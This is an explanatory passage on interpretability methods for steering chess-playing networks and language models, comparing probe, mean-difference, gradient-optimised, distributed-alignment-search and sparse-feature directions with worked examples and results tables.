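The mobility vector changes y by 0.22, over ten times as much as the random vector, but 0.12 of that change comes from raising the material reading by 0.4 pawns. Subtracting 0.4 times the material vector from the mobility vector brings the material reading back to zero and lowers the mobility reading to 0.96. The remaining change in y is about 0.096, which matches the correct value of 0.1 per standard deviation.

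The correction works here because the effects are additive and the two readings cover everything that affects y. In a real network, threats or king safety might explain part of the remaining effect, so the table should include them. If a vector raises y by much more than all the readings together predict, it is probably changing something that no probe measures.

No published experiment on a self-play chess network appears to include such a table for the evaluation, but an experiment on move choice suggests why one would be useful. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) used 40 puzzles per motif to compute separate steering vectors for forks, pins and skewers in Maia-1500, a network trained to predict the moves of human players rated around 1500. (A fork attacks two pieces at once, and a skewer attacks a valuable piece that shields another behind it.) They then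 measured how much the vectors raised the log-probability of the correct move in other puzzles.

Each vector alone raised the log-probability for its own motif by 0.40 on average, which multiplies the typical probability by about 1.5. With all three vectors active, the average gain was 0.80. In every combination of vectors, each motif's gain was at least about 1.5 times the gain from its own vector alone. If each vector helped only its own motif, the gains would have stayed about the same, so the fork vector must also help with pins or skewers, or the pin or skewer vector must help with forks.

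The changes in the policy support the same conclusion. Poupart and colleagues scaled each vector to change the distribution over moves by a KL divergence of about 0.1. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the vector's length, so adding three vectors together would give about 0.3 if their effects were unrelated and 0.9 if they were identical. The measured value was 0.69, which suggests that the vectors overlap heavily. They may all shift the policy toward forcing moves in general.

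Poupart and colleagues interpret the result as compatible tactical goals reinforcing each other, which is what they wanted. They also caution that a behavioural effect doesn't establish what a vector means. A table of each motif vector's effect on each motif's puzzles would separate the effect the vectors share from the effect specific to each motif. For example, if the fork vector raised the log-probability by 0.4 on forks and 0.3 on pins, most of its effect would not be specific to forks.

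### When the placebo has the larger effect

The pin study's placebo result may only mean that alignment between a king and a slider matters more than a pin. Besides pins, alignment includes checks, where nothing stands between the two, and threatened discovered checks, where the slider's own side can move a piece out of the way. A network that represented both concepts perfectly might well respond more strongly to alignment, just as a queen vector should have a larger effect than a pawn vector even in a network that takes pawns into account.

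To decide between the two explanations, one has to know how much each concept changes the evaluation of real positions. A researcher could build sets of three positions that are otherwise as similar as possible:

1. The slider is on a line with the king and pins a piece.
2. The slider is on the same line, but a second defender has moved between it and the king, so there is no pin.
3. The slider is off the line.

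The difference in evaluation between positions 2 and 3 measures the effect of alignment without a pin, and the difference between 1 and 2 measures what the pin adds. The corresponding differences in activations are the steering vectors. The researcher adds these vectors without scaling them to the same length, because an alignment may change the activations more than a pin does.

Suppose alignment changes the winning chances by four points in real positions and a pin changes them by another two. Steering effects of four points for alignment (the placebo) and two for the pin would then be consistent with a network that uses both directions, even though the placebo's effect is twice as large. Effects of four and 0.2 points would suggest that the network barely uses the pin direction, or that the direction misses most of the network's information about pins.

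Matching the average effect is not enough, since a vector that shifts every evaluation by two points regardless of the position would pass. The effect should also vary between positions as a real pin's does. Pinning a queen usually changes the evaluation more than pinning a pawn, and the vector should have no effect in positions without bishops, rooks or queens, where pins are impossible. A pin against the side to move should lower that side's evaluation and a pin against the opponent should raise it, so the two cases need separate labels.

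Contrasting positions have already overturned the label "fork detector" for one attention head in the chess network Maia-3. Attention heads are the parallel units through which a transformer layer moves information between squares. In *Fork Around and Find Out Part 2*, Litman studied how Maia-3 finds knight forks of the king and queen by removing the output of one head at a time. Head 5 in block 5 looked like a fork detector because removing it lowered the forking move's score by 2.94 logits on average, while removing any of the control heads changed the score by at most 0.14. Without head 5, the fork was no longer the network's first choice in 62 of 100 positions.

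However, the solution to every one of those positions was a knight move, and the head's attention pattern resembled the way a knight moves. When Litman tried other positions, the network still used the head for ordinary strong knight moves but not for pawns that forked a king and queen. In 250 positions with pawn forks, removing the head changed the move's score by only 0.10 on average. Removing it also raised the scores of pointless knight moves, so it seems to evaluate knight moves in general. Comparing it with other heads, like testing a random vector in steering, had ruled out the possibility that removing any head would lower the fork's score, but showing that the label was wrong required testing forks without a knight.

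## How are steering directions found by optimising their effect?

A probe direction or a mean difference comes from activations and labels alone, so it may have no effect on the network's output. To find an optimised direction, the researcher picks a target output, such as the evaluation or the probability of a certain kind of move, and calculates which vector changes it. The simplest way is to average the target's gradient over many positions. A more flexible way is to adjust the vector step by step until the steered network gives the desired output. Distributed alignment search looks for a direction along which swapping values between two positions has the same effect as swapping the concept itself.

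### Averaging a gradient

Let T be the target and **g**ₛ its gradient with respect to the activation on square s. Adding the same small vector **v** to all 64 squares changes T by approximately

ΔT ≈ Σₛ **g**ₛ·**v** = 64 **ḡ**·**v**

where **ḡ** is the average gradient over the squares. Among all vectors of a given length, the one that points along **ḡ** raises T the most. Averaging over positions as well gives the single vector that raises the average of T the most.

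Such a direction moves its own target by construction, at least for small steps. Leela T82 has 768 numbers per square, so a random unit vector typically has a component of only 1/√768, or 0.036, along **ḡ**. The gradient direction therefore moves the average of T about 28 times as far as a typical random vector, even in an untrained network. A larger effect on the target than random vectors have is not evidence that the network represents anything in particular along that direction.

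The average can also hide disagreement between positions. Suppose two positions have gradients (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.2). Their average is (0.1, 0.1), and a step of length 1 along it changes T by +0.71 in one position and −0.42 in the other. Scaling the average to length 1 hides how short it was. The length of the average gradient divided by the average length of the individual gradients shows how well the positions agree. This ratio is near 1 when they agree and near 0 when their gradients mostly cancel, and it is 0.15 in this example.

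For their steering experiment on T82, Sandmann and colleagues chose a target that combines the policy head with a Stockfish 8 term:

T = Σₘ π(m) Δcₘ

Here π(m) is the probability of move m, and Δcₘ is how much the move changes the term, from the moving player's point of view. T, which Sandmann and colleagues call the concept preference, is the average change in the concept when moves are drawn from the policy.

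Imagine a position with three legal moves. A cautious move has a probability of 60% and improves the term by 20 centipawns, a neutral one has 30% and changes nothing, and a sacrifice has 10% and worsens it by 50. The preference is 12 + 0 − 5 = 7 centipawns. Raising the score of a move before the policy head converts scores to probabilities changes T at the rate

π(m)(Δcₘ − T)

which is +7.8 for the cautious move, −2.1 for the neutral one and −5.7 for the sacrifice. A small step against these rates therefore takes probability from the cautious move and gives it to the other two. The neutral move gains more percentage points, but the sacrifice gains more relative to its original 10%. Because of the factor π(m), moves that the network hardly considers contribute little to the direction.

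Under this definition, "material" means something different from what it means for a probe. The gradient direction for material makes the policy favour captures and promotions, the moves that win material immediately. It need not resemble the direction that represents being a pawn ahead, since a player who is already a pawn ahead may have no reason to capture anything.

### Steering Leela away from safe play

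Sandmann and colleagues calculated the gradients on 10,000 positions from CCRL, an archive of games between chess engines. They averaged these over the positions and their 64 squares to get one vector of 768 numbers for each concept at each layer. They then scaled each vector to α times the layer's average activation norm and added it to every square, using twelve values of α from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.25, excluding zero. At α = 0.5, a vector at right angles to the activation turns it by about 27 degrees, which is large enough that the first-order calculation no longer guarantees even the sign of the effect.

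They then tested the steered policy on 10,000 Lichess puzzles, choosing the steering strength on one half and measuring the solve rate on the other. The largest gain came from the term for the opponent's threats at layer 13, the second-to-last layer, with a negative strength. With this steering, the policy gives less weight to defending against threats.

| Steering | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 88.6% |
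| Opponent's threats, layer 13 | 92.4% |
| Concept, layer and strength all chosen on the other half | 92.3% |
| Opponent's king safety, layer 2 (strength chosen on all puzzles) | 92.1% |
| Own king safety, layer 13 | 90.9% |

The third row reduces the risk of reporting a concept and layer that scored best by chance among the many tried. A safety-related concept was selected in all 200 splits, and in 180 of them it was the opponent's threats at layer 13.

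Steering at layer 13 with α = −0.5, the best strength on the full set, made T82 solve 519 puzzles it had missed and miss 129 it had solved. This difference is far larger than chance would produce if gains and losses were equally likely. With the same setting, T82 also solved 71.7% of a separate set of 8,595 "forgotten" puzzles, which it gets right at an intermediate layer but wrong in its final output when unsteered. Sandmann and colleagues did not use this set to choose the setting, and removed 53 puzzles that appeared in both sets.

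They interpret the forgotten puzzles as correct solutions that a learned preference for safety overrides in the last layers. Steering solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the original set, but also 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. If these two groups make up all of T82's failures, about 280 of the 519 new solutions came from the first group and 240 from the second. Removing an override explains the gains in the first group well, but those in the second need a broader explanation, such as a general shift towards risky moves that happens to suit puzzles.

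Steering early in the network worked almost as well. At layer 2, the vector for the opponent's king safety reached 92.1%, though it lost 186 previously solved puzzles instead of 129. To find out how such an early change helped, Sandmann and colleagues read out the policy after every layer by passing the activation directly to the policy head. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that this vector recovered, the probability of the correct move stayed close to its value without steering for most of the network, and about three quarters of the gain in its log-odds arose in the final layer. The early vector seems to have weakened the late override more than it improved the search for a solution. The result also shows that a direction can work best at a different layer from the one where the relevant computation takes place.

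Sandmann and colleagues repeated the procedure for material, mobility and the remaining Stockfish terms, and plotted the results without listing the solve rates. Where these terms beat the average of the 50 random vectors, their gains were smaller than those of the safety terms and varied more between layers. Steering was usually least effective in the middle layers.

### What the extra puzzles are evidence for

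Sandmann and colleagues optimised the vectors to change a Stockfish term, T, using gradients from ordinary engine games, and never optimised for solving puzzles. Comparing the vectors with random ones is therefore a meaningful test of whether they improve puzzle solving. The same comparison would be uninformative for T, because the method is designed to change it.

However, the test is only partly independent. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, and in 68.3% T82 plays a quiet move instead. A vector that makes the policy less cautious will therefore tend to help it solve more of these puzzles, whether or not the vector affects anything as specific as the opponent's threats. The earlier comparison of concepts by move type reduces but does not remove this worry for three of the four safety concepts. A further control would be to shuffle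 the values Δcₘ among the legal moves of each position and recalculate the gradient, which would keep the optimisation but destroy the concept. Shuffling only within each move type (captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves) would keep any preference for a type of move but remove the rest of the concept.

Before steering, Sandmann and colleagues measured the concept preference of each layer's policy and found that late layers increasingly favour the player's own king safety and fewer threats from the opponent. For all four safety concepts, steering against this trend gave the best results. This agreement in sign is stronger evidence than the size of the gain, because there would be no reason to expect it if the directions helped merely by disturbing the last layer.

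These results don't cover the value head, which also underestimates the chance of winning at the start of a forgotten puzzle. On average, it predicts a 21.6% chance of a win, 42.1% of a draw and 36.3% of a loss. After the solution move, its estimated win probability for the player who made the move rises to 75.6%. The policy and value heads are consistent with each other, since averaging the win probabilities after each legal move, weighted by the policy, gives 23.0%, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%.

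That consistency suggests a further test. The solution move has 16.9% of the policy's probability in these puzzles and contributes 12.8 of the 23.0 percentage points in the weighted average. If steering raised its probability to 60% and reduced the probabilities of all other moves in proportion, the weighted average would rise to about 50%. A researcher could compare this number with the value head's estimate under the same steering. If the estimate stayed near 22%, the vector would have changed the choice of move without changing the assessment of the position.

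### Learning the vector

The gradient describes the network's response at the unsteered activation. A learned vector can also take into account how the response changes along the way. The procedure for an evaluation would be as follows:

1. Collect pairs of positions, one with an extra pawn and one without, and record the evaluation y⁺ of the position with the pawn.
2. Start with a vector **v** of zeros. Add it to the activation **h**⁻ of each position without the pawn and run the remaining layers.
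3. Calculate the loss, for example the average of (y(**h**⁻ + **v**) − y⁺)² plus a penalty on the length of **v**.
4. Use backpropagation to find how the loss depends on **v**, leaving the network's weights unchanged, and move **v** a little in the direction that reduces it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and test the final vector on new pairs.

Nishant Subramani, Nivedita Suresh and Matthew Peters used this approach on a language model in 2022. For a given sentence, they could usually find a vector that made the unchanged model produce that sentence almost perfectly. This shows that the method is powerful but also risky, because the vector can simply store the desired output. In AlphaZero's chess network, a vector with a separate entry for each channel and square has 16,384 free numbers. With 5,000 training positions, a small vector of this kind could shift each evaluation by whatever amount the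 researcher asks for, even if those amounts have nothing to do with a concept. A vector shared by all of Leela's squares has only 768 numbers, so it is much less able to do this.

Even with more data, the optimised vector may not represent an extra pawn. The loss depends only on the evaluation, so if the extra pawn raises y by about 0.3 in most of the training positions, any vector that raises y by 0.3 everywhere will score well, including one that represents a safer king or a better position in general. One could choose pairs in which the pawn's value varies widely, so that a constant shift fits badly, or add a penalty when the policy differs from that of the real position with the pawn.

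### Distributed alignment search

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS). The method starts from a causal model, a simple account of how the network might compute its answer. For chess, the evaluation in such a model might depend on the material balance and on everything else about the position. DAS then searches for the part of the activation that plays the role of the material balance, which is a stricter requirement than changing the output.

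It does this by exchanging values between inputs. Let A be a position with level material and B a position in which the side to move is a pawn ahead. For a unit vector **v**, the exchange replaces A's component along **v** with B's:

**h**_A′ = **h**_A + (**v**·**h**_B − **v**·**h**_A)**v**

The remaining layers run on **h**_A′. If **v** carries the material balance, the resulting evaluation should match that of A with one more pawn, which the researcher can measure by adding a pawn to the board. DAS adjusts **v** by gradient descent to reduce the difference between the two evaluations over many pairs. For a concept that needs more than one dimension, it learns several orthogonal vectors and exchanges the components along all of them. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a variant that also learns how many dimensions each variable needs.

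Unlike ordinary steering, the exchange has no free strength α. The difference between A and B along **v** sets the length of the change, so the method cannot reach the target by adding an implausibly long vector. If DAS finds a direction for material, the difference in **v**·**h** per pawn is also a natural strength for steering along it.

The usual measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of exchanges after which the network gives the output that the causal model predicts. For an evaluation, the average error is more informative because there is no single correct answer to match. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out that the measure assumes each variable has its own set of activations, which may not be true in real networks. In chess, material and mobility would probably share some activations.

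A subspace with a perfect score may also consist of smaller parts. In one of their two experiments, Geiger and colleagues found a part of a network's activations that perfectly matched whether one word entails another, but it was made up of smaller parts that represented the identities of the words. A subspace that transfers "material" between chess positions might likewise break down into separate counts of queens, rooks and pawns.

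The choice of pairs matters as much as the search. In the earlier two-unit example, x₁ = c + n, x₂ = n and V = x₁ + x₂, where c is the concept. If A and B differ only in c, exchanging along (1, 0) changes V by the right amount. Exchanging along (1, 1)/√2 does too, because the smaller difference along this direction has a proportionally larger effect on V. The two directions are 45 degrees apart, but they fit these pairs equally well, so DAS could return either. Pairs that also differ in n show that neither direction isolates the concept, because the first transfers the difference in n once and the second transfers it twice. No single direction works here, since the same vector must be used both to read the concept from B and to write it into A.

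### Dormant directions

Can an optimised direction have the intended effect and still play no part in the network's normal computation? Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that it can, and illustrate the point with a network small enough to check by hand. Its input is a number x, it has three hidden units, and its output is y:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x
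y = 2h₂ + h₃ = x

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The unit h₁ is disconnected, meaning it varies with the input but does not affect the output. The unit h₂ is dormant, meaning it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines these two units. If the original input is x = 1 and the other is x = 5, exchanging values along this direction changes the hidden activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. A real input of 5 would give the same output, even though h₃ is still 1 here. This happens because h₁ differs between the two inputs, and the exchange turns part of that difference into a change in h₂, which affects the output.

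Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small, a language model. Given a sentence about Mary and John at a store, in which John hands some milk to someone, the model fills in "Mary", the name that appears only once. Its computation partly depends on which name comes first in the sentence. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for this information in the residual stream after a middle layer, which corresponds to the trunk activation between two layers of a chess transformer, and inside that layer's feed-forward sublayer, which expands 768 numbers to 3,072 and then compresses them again. At least 2,304 of those 3,072 dimensions have no effect on what follows, so the sublayer contains many disconnected directions.

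They measured the percentage by which each exchange reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A 100% reduction removes the preference, and a larger reduction reverses it.

| What they exchanged | Reduction in preference | Predictions changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Entire feed-forward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
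| Entire residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in it | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Gradient direction in it | 111.5% | 45.1% |

In the feed-forward sublayer, exchanging one direction had a much larger effect than exchanging the full activation, and most of that effect vanished when the part of the direction that cannot influence the output on its own was removed. In the residual stream, removing that part made little difference. Makelov and colleagues also calculated a gradient direction in the residual stream, targeting the attention that later heads pay to the two names. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. Two different optimisations therefore found nearly the same direction, which is good evidence that the network uses it.

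Makelov and colleagues also replaced the feed-forward sublayer's weights with random numbers and still found a direction inside it, with an even stronger effect than the original direction. This makes the feed-forward result even harder to interpret as a discovery about GPT-2.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that real inputs vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction will often have a disconnected part. They apply the test from GPT-2 to h₃, the direction in the small network that everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing the part that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and exchanging along this vector changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction would fail the test.

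This counterexample depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define the exchange for unit vectors, and scaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1 brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues mention the scaling in a footnote, but state that it would make the discrepancy larger. Even with scaling, the small network does not work as an illustration, because its output is a single number. Removing the ignored part from the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves a vector on the same line as (0, 0.4, 0.2), so the misleading direction also passes the test. The test can only distinguish directions in a component with several outputs, such as the sublayer in GPT-2.

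Makelov and colleagues concede that the roles of the three hidden units depend on the choice of axes, and that a suitable rotation turns the misleading direction into the faithful one. They argue that the illusion can still occur in a real network because such a rotation would have to mix the feed-forward activation with the residual stream, which are separate components. Whether this argument is convincing depends on whether an explanation should respect the boundaries between components.

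Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The feed-forward direction changed only 4.2% of predictions, while the model solves the task 91.6% of the time, so they consider the search for that direction a failure. They add that a large reduction in preference can be trivial. For example, lowering the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the preference but doesn't change the model's behaviour.

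That example is mathematically right, but it does not match the experiment. The average preference was 3.5 on a logarithmic scale, or odds of about 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of it would lower the odds to between 6 and 7 to 1, which is a large change even if the top prediction stays the same. The objection is even weaker for a chess evaluation, where the output of interest is the number itself. If a direction produced half of the expected shift in y through a dormant pathway, that would be a serious error in a steering study, whether or not any move changed.

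Wu and colleagues' criticism of a further experiment is more convincing. For factual recall, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction may only insert the desired answer, and that researchers should train DAS on many examples and test it on different ones. The two groups agree on the residual stream, where Wu and colleagues reproduced the result with 70% accuracy.

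### What held-out tests can catch

Testing on separate positions protects against overfitting the vector to its training examples and against choosing a strength or layer that worked by chance, but not against a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues tested their GPT-2 directions on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates. The feed-forward direction still reduced the preference by 46.7%, because the disconnected part also tracks the order of the names in new sentences.

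The steering location determines whether information can bypass the steered activations. Between two layers of a chess network's trunk, none can, because the activations on all 64 squares are the only route from the board to the two heads. Inside a feed-forward sublayer, the residual connection carries most of the information past the sublayer, and Makelov and colleagues found the misleading direction in this kind of setting. Swapping the whole sublayer activation between two positions is a check that takes little compute. In the trunk, the same check is uninformative, because swapping all the activations must reproduce the other position's evaluation.

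Even in the trunk, steering can push activations in directions that real positions never use. Activations from AlphaZero's games span about half of the dimensions at layer 19 and a third in the wide layer of the value head. Training does little to make the later weights ignore the unused dimensions, because activations from games never extend into them. A gradient of the evaluation can therefore point partly into these dimensions, and steering along it would raise the evaluation through activations that no game has produced. DAS has less of this problem in the trunk, because exchanging values between positions has no effect along a direction where they do not differ, but it can still combine such a direction with one that does vary.

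A researcher can measure the problem by splitting an optimised vector into the parts inside and outside the span of real activations, then steering with each part at the length it has in the full vector. If the outside part causes most of the change in evaluation, the optimisation has exploited the network more than it has revealed how the network judges positions. This test is too lenient when real positions vary only slightly along a direction, so it also helps to compare the steered value of **v**·**h** with its range over ordinary games. A vector that pushes this value far outside that range is effectively dormant, even if it lies within the span.

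## How do probe-derived and optimised directions compare?

No published study appears to compare how probe-derived and optimised directions affect a chess network's value head. The pin study used mean-difference directions to change a network's predicted value. Sandmann and colleagues optimised their directions, but measured the effect on Leela's choice of move. The closest comparisons come from language models, a few of which play chess.

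### A fair comparison

The probe-derived and optimised directions should come from the same layer of the same network and have the same length and form. If the optimised direction has a separate entry for every square, the probe needs separate weights for every square too. The researcher fits both directions on one set of positions, chooses penalties and steering strengths on another, and measures the effects on a third. Any search over layers has to include both directions.

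The comparison also depends on what the optimised direction is trained to do. For small steps at least, the average gradient of the evaluation gives the largest shift that a vector of that length can cause, so it serves better as an upper bound than as a competing direction. A closer comparison is a vector trained to reproduce the effect of an extra pawn in many positions. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) uses a similar control in language models. It trains an added vector to make correct final answers more probable, keeps the version with the lowest validation loss, and then tests whether the model's new answers are correct more often. In chess, one could train the vector on the evaluation and then check the material reading at a later layer, which the training did not use.

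The easiest comparison to make is the angle θ between the probe's weight vector and the average gradient of the evaluation. For small steps of equal length, moving along the probe direction changes the average evaluation by cos θ times as much as moving along the gradient. In Leela T82, which represents each square with 768 numbers, a cosine of 0.3 would give 30% of the maximum effect, about eight times that of a typical random vector. Comparing the two effects at equal length therefore adds no information beyond the angle unless the steps are large enough for the network's response to become nonlinear.

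The evaluation shift per pawn of probe reading depends on the same angle:

probe direction: (‖**g**‖ / ‖**w**‖) × cos θ

gradient direction: (‖**g**‖ / ‖**w**‖) / cos θ

Suppose that **g** and **w** have equal lengths, cos θ is 0.3, and a real pawn adds 0.3 to y, the evaluation before squashing. For each pawn added to the probe's reading, the probe direction then adds 0.3 to y, the same as a real pawn, while the gradient direction adds 3.3. The gradient direction always has the larger ratio of change in y to change in the probe's reading, by a factor of 1/cos²θ, however the network represents material. A large effect with little change in the probe's reading is therefore the normal result of optimising for the evaluation, and doesn't show that the probe missed how the network represents material.

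The vector may produce such an effect through another concept, such as king safety, or by pushing the activations into dimensions that real positions never use. The network may also store material in a form that the probe can't read. Probes at a later layer, as in the specificity test, help to distinguish these explanations. If the material reading there rises by about as much as an extra pawn would raise it, the vector probably does carry material.

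A match between the steered and unsteered networks can measure the loss of playing strength. The steered network chooses the move that leads to the worst evaluation for the opponent. A vector that added the same amount to y in every position would not change its choice of moves, so a loss of strength means steering has made the network worse at telling good positions from bad ones. Poupart and colleagues point out that the probability of a puzzle's solution reflects tactical preference more than playing strength, which makes puzzles a poor substitute for games. After 5,000 games, the margin of error on the score is still about 1.4 percentage points, or 10 Elo.

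| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Small angle, and both directions shift the evaluation by the expected amount per pawn | Both methods found a direction that the network uses for material |
| Large angle; the probe direction has the expected effect and the optimised one a much larger effect | The network uses material, but other things move the evaluation more |
| The probe direction has little effect; the optimised one has a large effect and raises the later material reading | The network uses material along a direction other than the probe's |
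| The optimised direction has a large effect, but the later material reading hardly changes | The effect comes from another concept or from unnatural activations |
| Many other readings change and the network plays worse | The vector is damaging the network |

### Player skill in a chess language model

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) compared a probe vector with a mean-difference vector by how well the steered network played. Karvonen trained language models with 8 and 16 layers to predict the next character in 16 million human games written as text. The models have no value head and do not take a board as input.

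Knowing how good the players are helps predict how a game continues. A linear probe on the 16-layer model distinguished players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained model. Subtracting the probe's low-skill weights from its high-skill weights gives one steering vector. Karvonen obtained a second by averaging activations over 2,000 games between strong players and subtracting the average over 2,000 games between weak ones.

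The steered models then played against Stockfish 16 at its lowest level. Some games started from the normal position and others after 20 random moves. The percentages are scores, with a draw counting half:

| Model and aim | No steering | Probe vector | Mean-difference vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, raise skill (random start) | 16.7% | 42.2% | 43.2% |
| 8 layers, raise skill (random start) | 15.7% | 24.7% | 31.3% |
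| 16 layers, lower skill (normal start) | 69.6% | 7.9% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, lower skill (normal start) | 49.6% | 3.8% | 5.5% |

Karvonen writes that the mean-difference vectors were more successful in all tests. The top two rows are consistent with this, although the one-point difference in the 16-layer model could easily be chance. In the bottom two rows, however, the aim was to reduce the score, and the probe vectors reduced it further.

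The comparison was also not made under equal conditions. Karvonen scaled the probe vectors to length 1 before multiplying them by a coefficient, but left the mean-difference vectors at their original length, so the coefficients don't show which push was larger. In the 16-layer model, the vectors also raised skill most at different layers, 11 to 15 for the mean-difference vector and 13 to 15 for the probe vector. Karvonen did require over 98% of the steered model's moves to remain legal, which limited how much steering could damage its play.

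Neither vector was optimised for its effect on play, so this comparison is between two ways of using labels. It shows that a probe direction can have a large effect on behaviour, but the size of the effect depends on the starting position. From the normal position, the mean-difference vector raised the 16-layer model's score only from 69.6% to 72.3%. After random moves, the skill probe classified 99.4% of games as played by weak players, so steering may mainly have corrected the model's internal estimate that it was continuing a bad game.

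Karvonen also tried to equalise the probe's output across positions instead of the vector's length. To delete a piece from the model's internal board, he chose the strength on each move so that the probe's output for that piece would fall to −10. This worked about one or two percentage points worse than a fixed strength. For a numerical concept such as material, a fixed vector already changes a linear probe's output by the same amount in every position, so the two methods are the same.

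### Probe edits against sparse-autoencoder edits

*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026) compares directions from linear probes with directions from sparse autoencoders. As in Davis and Sukthankar's experiment, each edit is meant to erase the piece that a 12-layer language model would otherwise move. If the edit works, the model should give its probability to moves that would be legal without that piece. Every edit vector is half as long as the normalised activation.

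| Edit | Probability on moves legal without the piece |
|---|---|
| None | 41.0% |
| Sparse-autoencoder directions | about 41% |
| Linear probe direction | 88.8% |

The paper's summary reports success rates of 88% for probes and 41% for sparse autoencoders. The unedited model already scores 41.0%, because it gives some probability to moves by other pieces, and the autoencoder edits improved on this by a statistically significant but negligible amount. Random vectors of the same length as the probe vectors left the model's preferred move unchanged in 98.75% of cases, compared with 0.05% for the probe vectors.

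The autoencoder directions came from two methods. One fitted a probe to the autoencoder's features and converted its weights back into an activation, and the other averaged the features over boards with and without the piece. Probes on these features were also poor at identifying what was on the board. At best they matched an ordinary probe at layer 3, and in most cases they did worse than a probe on the model's input embeddings. The experiment therefore compares directions that identify the concept well with directions that identify it poorly. Comparing an accurate probe with an optimised direction could give quite different results.

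As in the pin study, probe accuracy was a poor predictor of the best layer to edit. The probes were most accurate at layers 7 and 8, but editing worked best between layers 3 and 7.

Two kinds of probe agree much more closely in the board game Othello. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) studies a language model that predicts legal Othello moves. An ordinary linear probe has 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states (mine, the opponent's or empty). The paper's structured probe builds each combination from a vector for the square and a vector for the state. Edits based on either probe changed the predicted legal moves almost exactly as intended, and the reading directions of the largest structured probe were nearly the same as the linear probe's.

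That agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show how the steering vectors compare. Lee and colleagues compared the directions the probes use for reading, while the structured probe steers along a different vector, calculated with a pseudo-inverse. They also got the near-perfect scores by trying a range of strengths on every test position, and a fixed strength might do worse.

### Sparse features in Leela

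Sparse features are a third source of directions. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how active it is, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the activation. A feature therefore has separate vectors for reading and steering, whereas a probe direction is used for both.

Lin and colleagues trained sparse replacements for the attention and feed-forward sublayers in all 15 layers of Leela's BT4. Each replacement has 16,384 features, of which 30 are active on any square. The two features that track the evaluation are in the last layer, just before the value head. However, Lin and colleagues measured only how steering other features affected move probabilities.

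Those effects were close to linear. For each of 100 positions, Lin and colleagues picked ten active features at random and varied the steering strength from −2 to 2. The absolute correlation between steering strength and the probability of the network's preferred move averaged 0.96. If the evaluation also responds linearly, a researcher could estimate a value feature's effect by testing one or two strengths.

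Even a large effect from adding the "high value" feature would be weak evidence about material. The label describes the network's output rather than a reason for it, so adding the feature should raise the evaluation almost by definition. Lin and colleagues' two sets of replacements also contain almost half a million features between them. Choosing the one most strongly linked to the evaluation is optimisation by search, even though nobody trained the feature for that purpose. It would be more informative to measure how much the feature's activity changes when a pawn is added to the board, and to check whether a material probe's direction points along the feature's decoder vector.

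A single feature can also capture only part of the information the network relies on. In the position where BT4 missed a checkmate, Lin and colleagues found features in layers 1, 7 and 8 that carry information about a bishop's control of the mating square. Their decoder vectors were similar, with cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.97. Blocking the input from the bishop's square to all three features lowered the mating move's probability only from 28.8% to 23.4%, but steering against the features at double strength lowered it to 0.7%. A direction in the trunk after layer 8 would act on the sum of all contributions like these, so probe directions are less prone to this problem.

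### Larger comparisons in language models

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, covering 500 concepts in two sizes of the language model Gemma-2. Each method gets 144 examples per concept. The benchmark tests how well the resulting direction detects the concept in text and steers the model to write about it. Another language model rates the steered text from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria, which are presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

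Detection is measured as the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than one without it:

| Direction | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Vector trained for both detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained for steering only | 0.912 | 0.026 |

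The probe and the mean difference detect concepts equally well, but the mean difference steers more than twice as well. The vector trained only for steering unexpectedly came last. This may be partly because training gives that vector a particular length, while the benchmark rescales every vector before testing it. An optimised direction can lose its effect when the test conditions differ from those in training.

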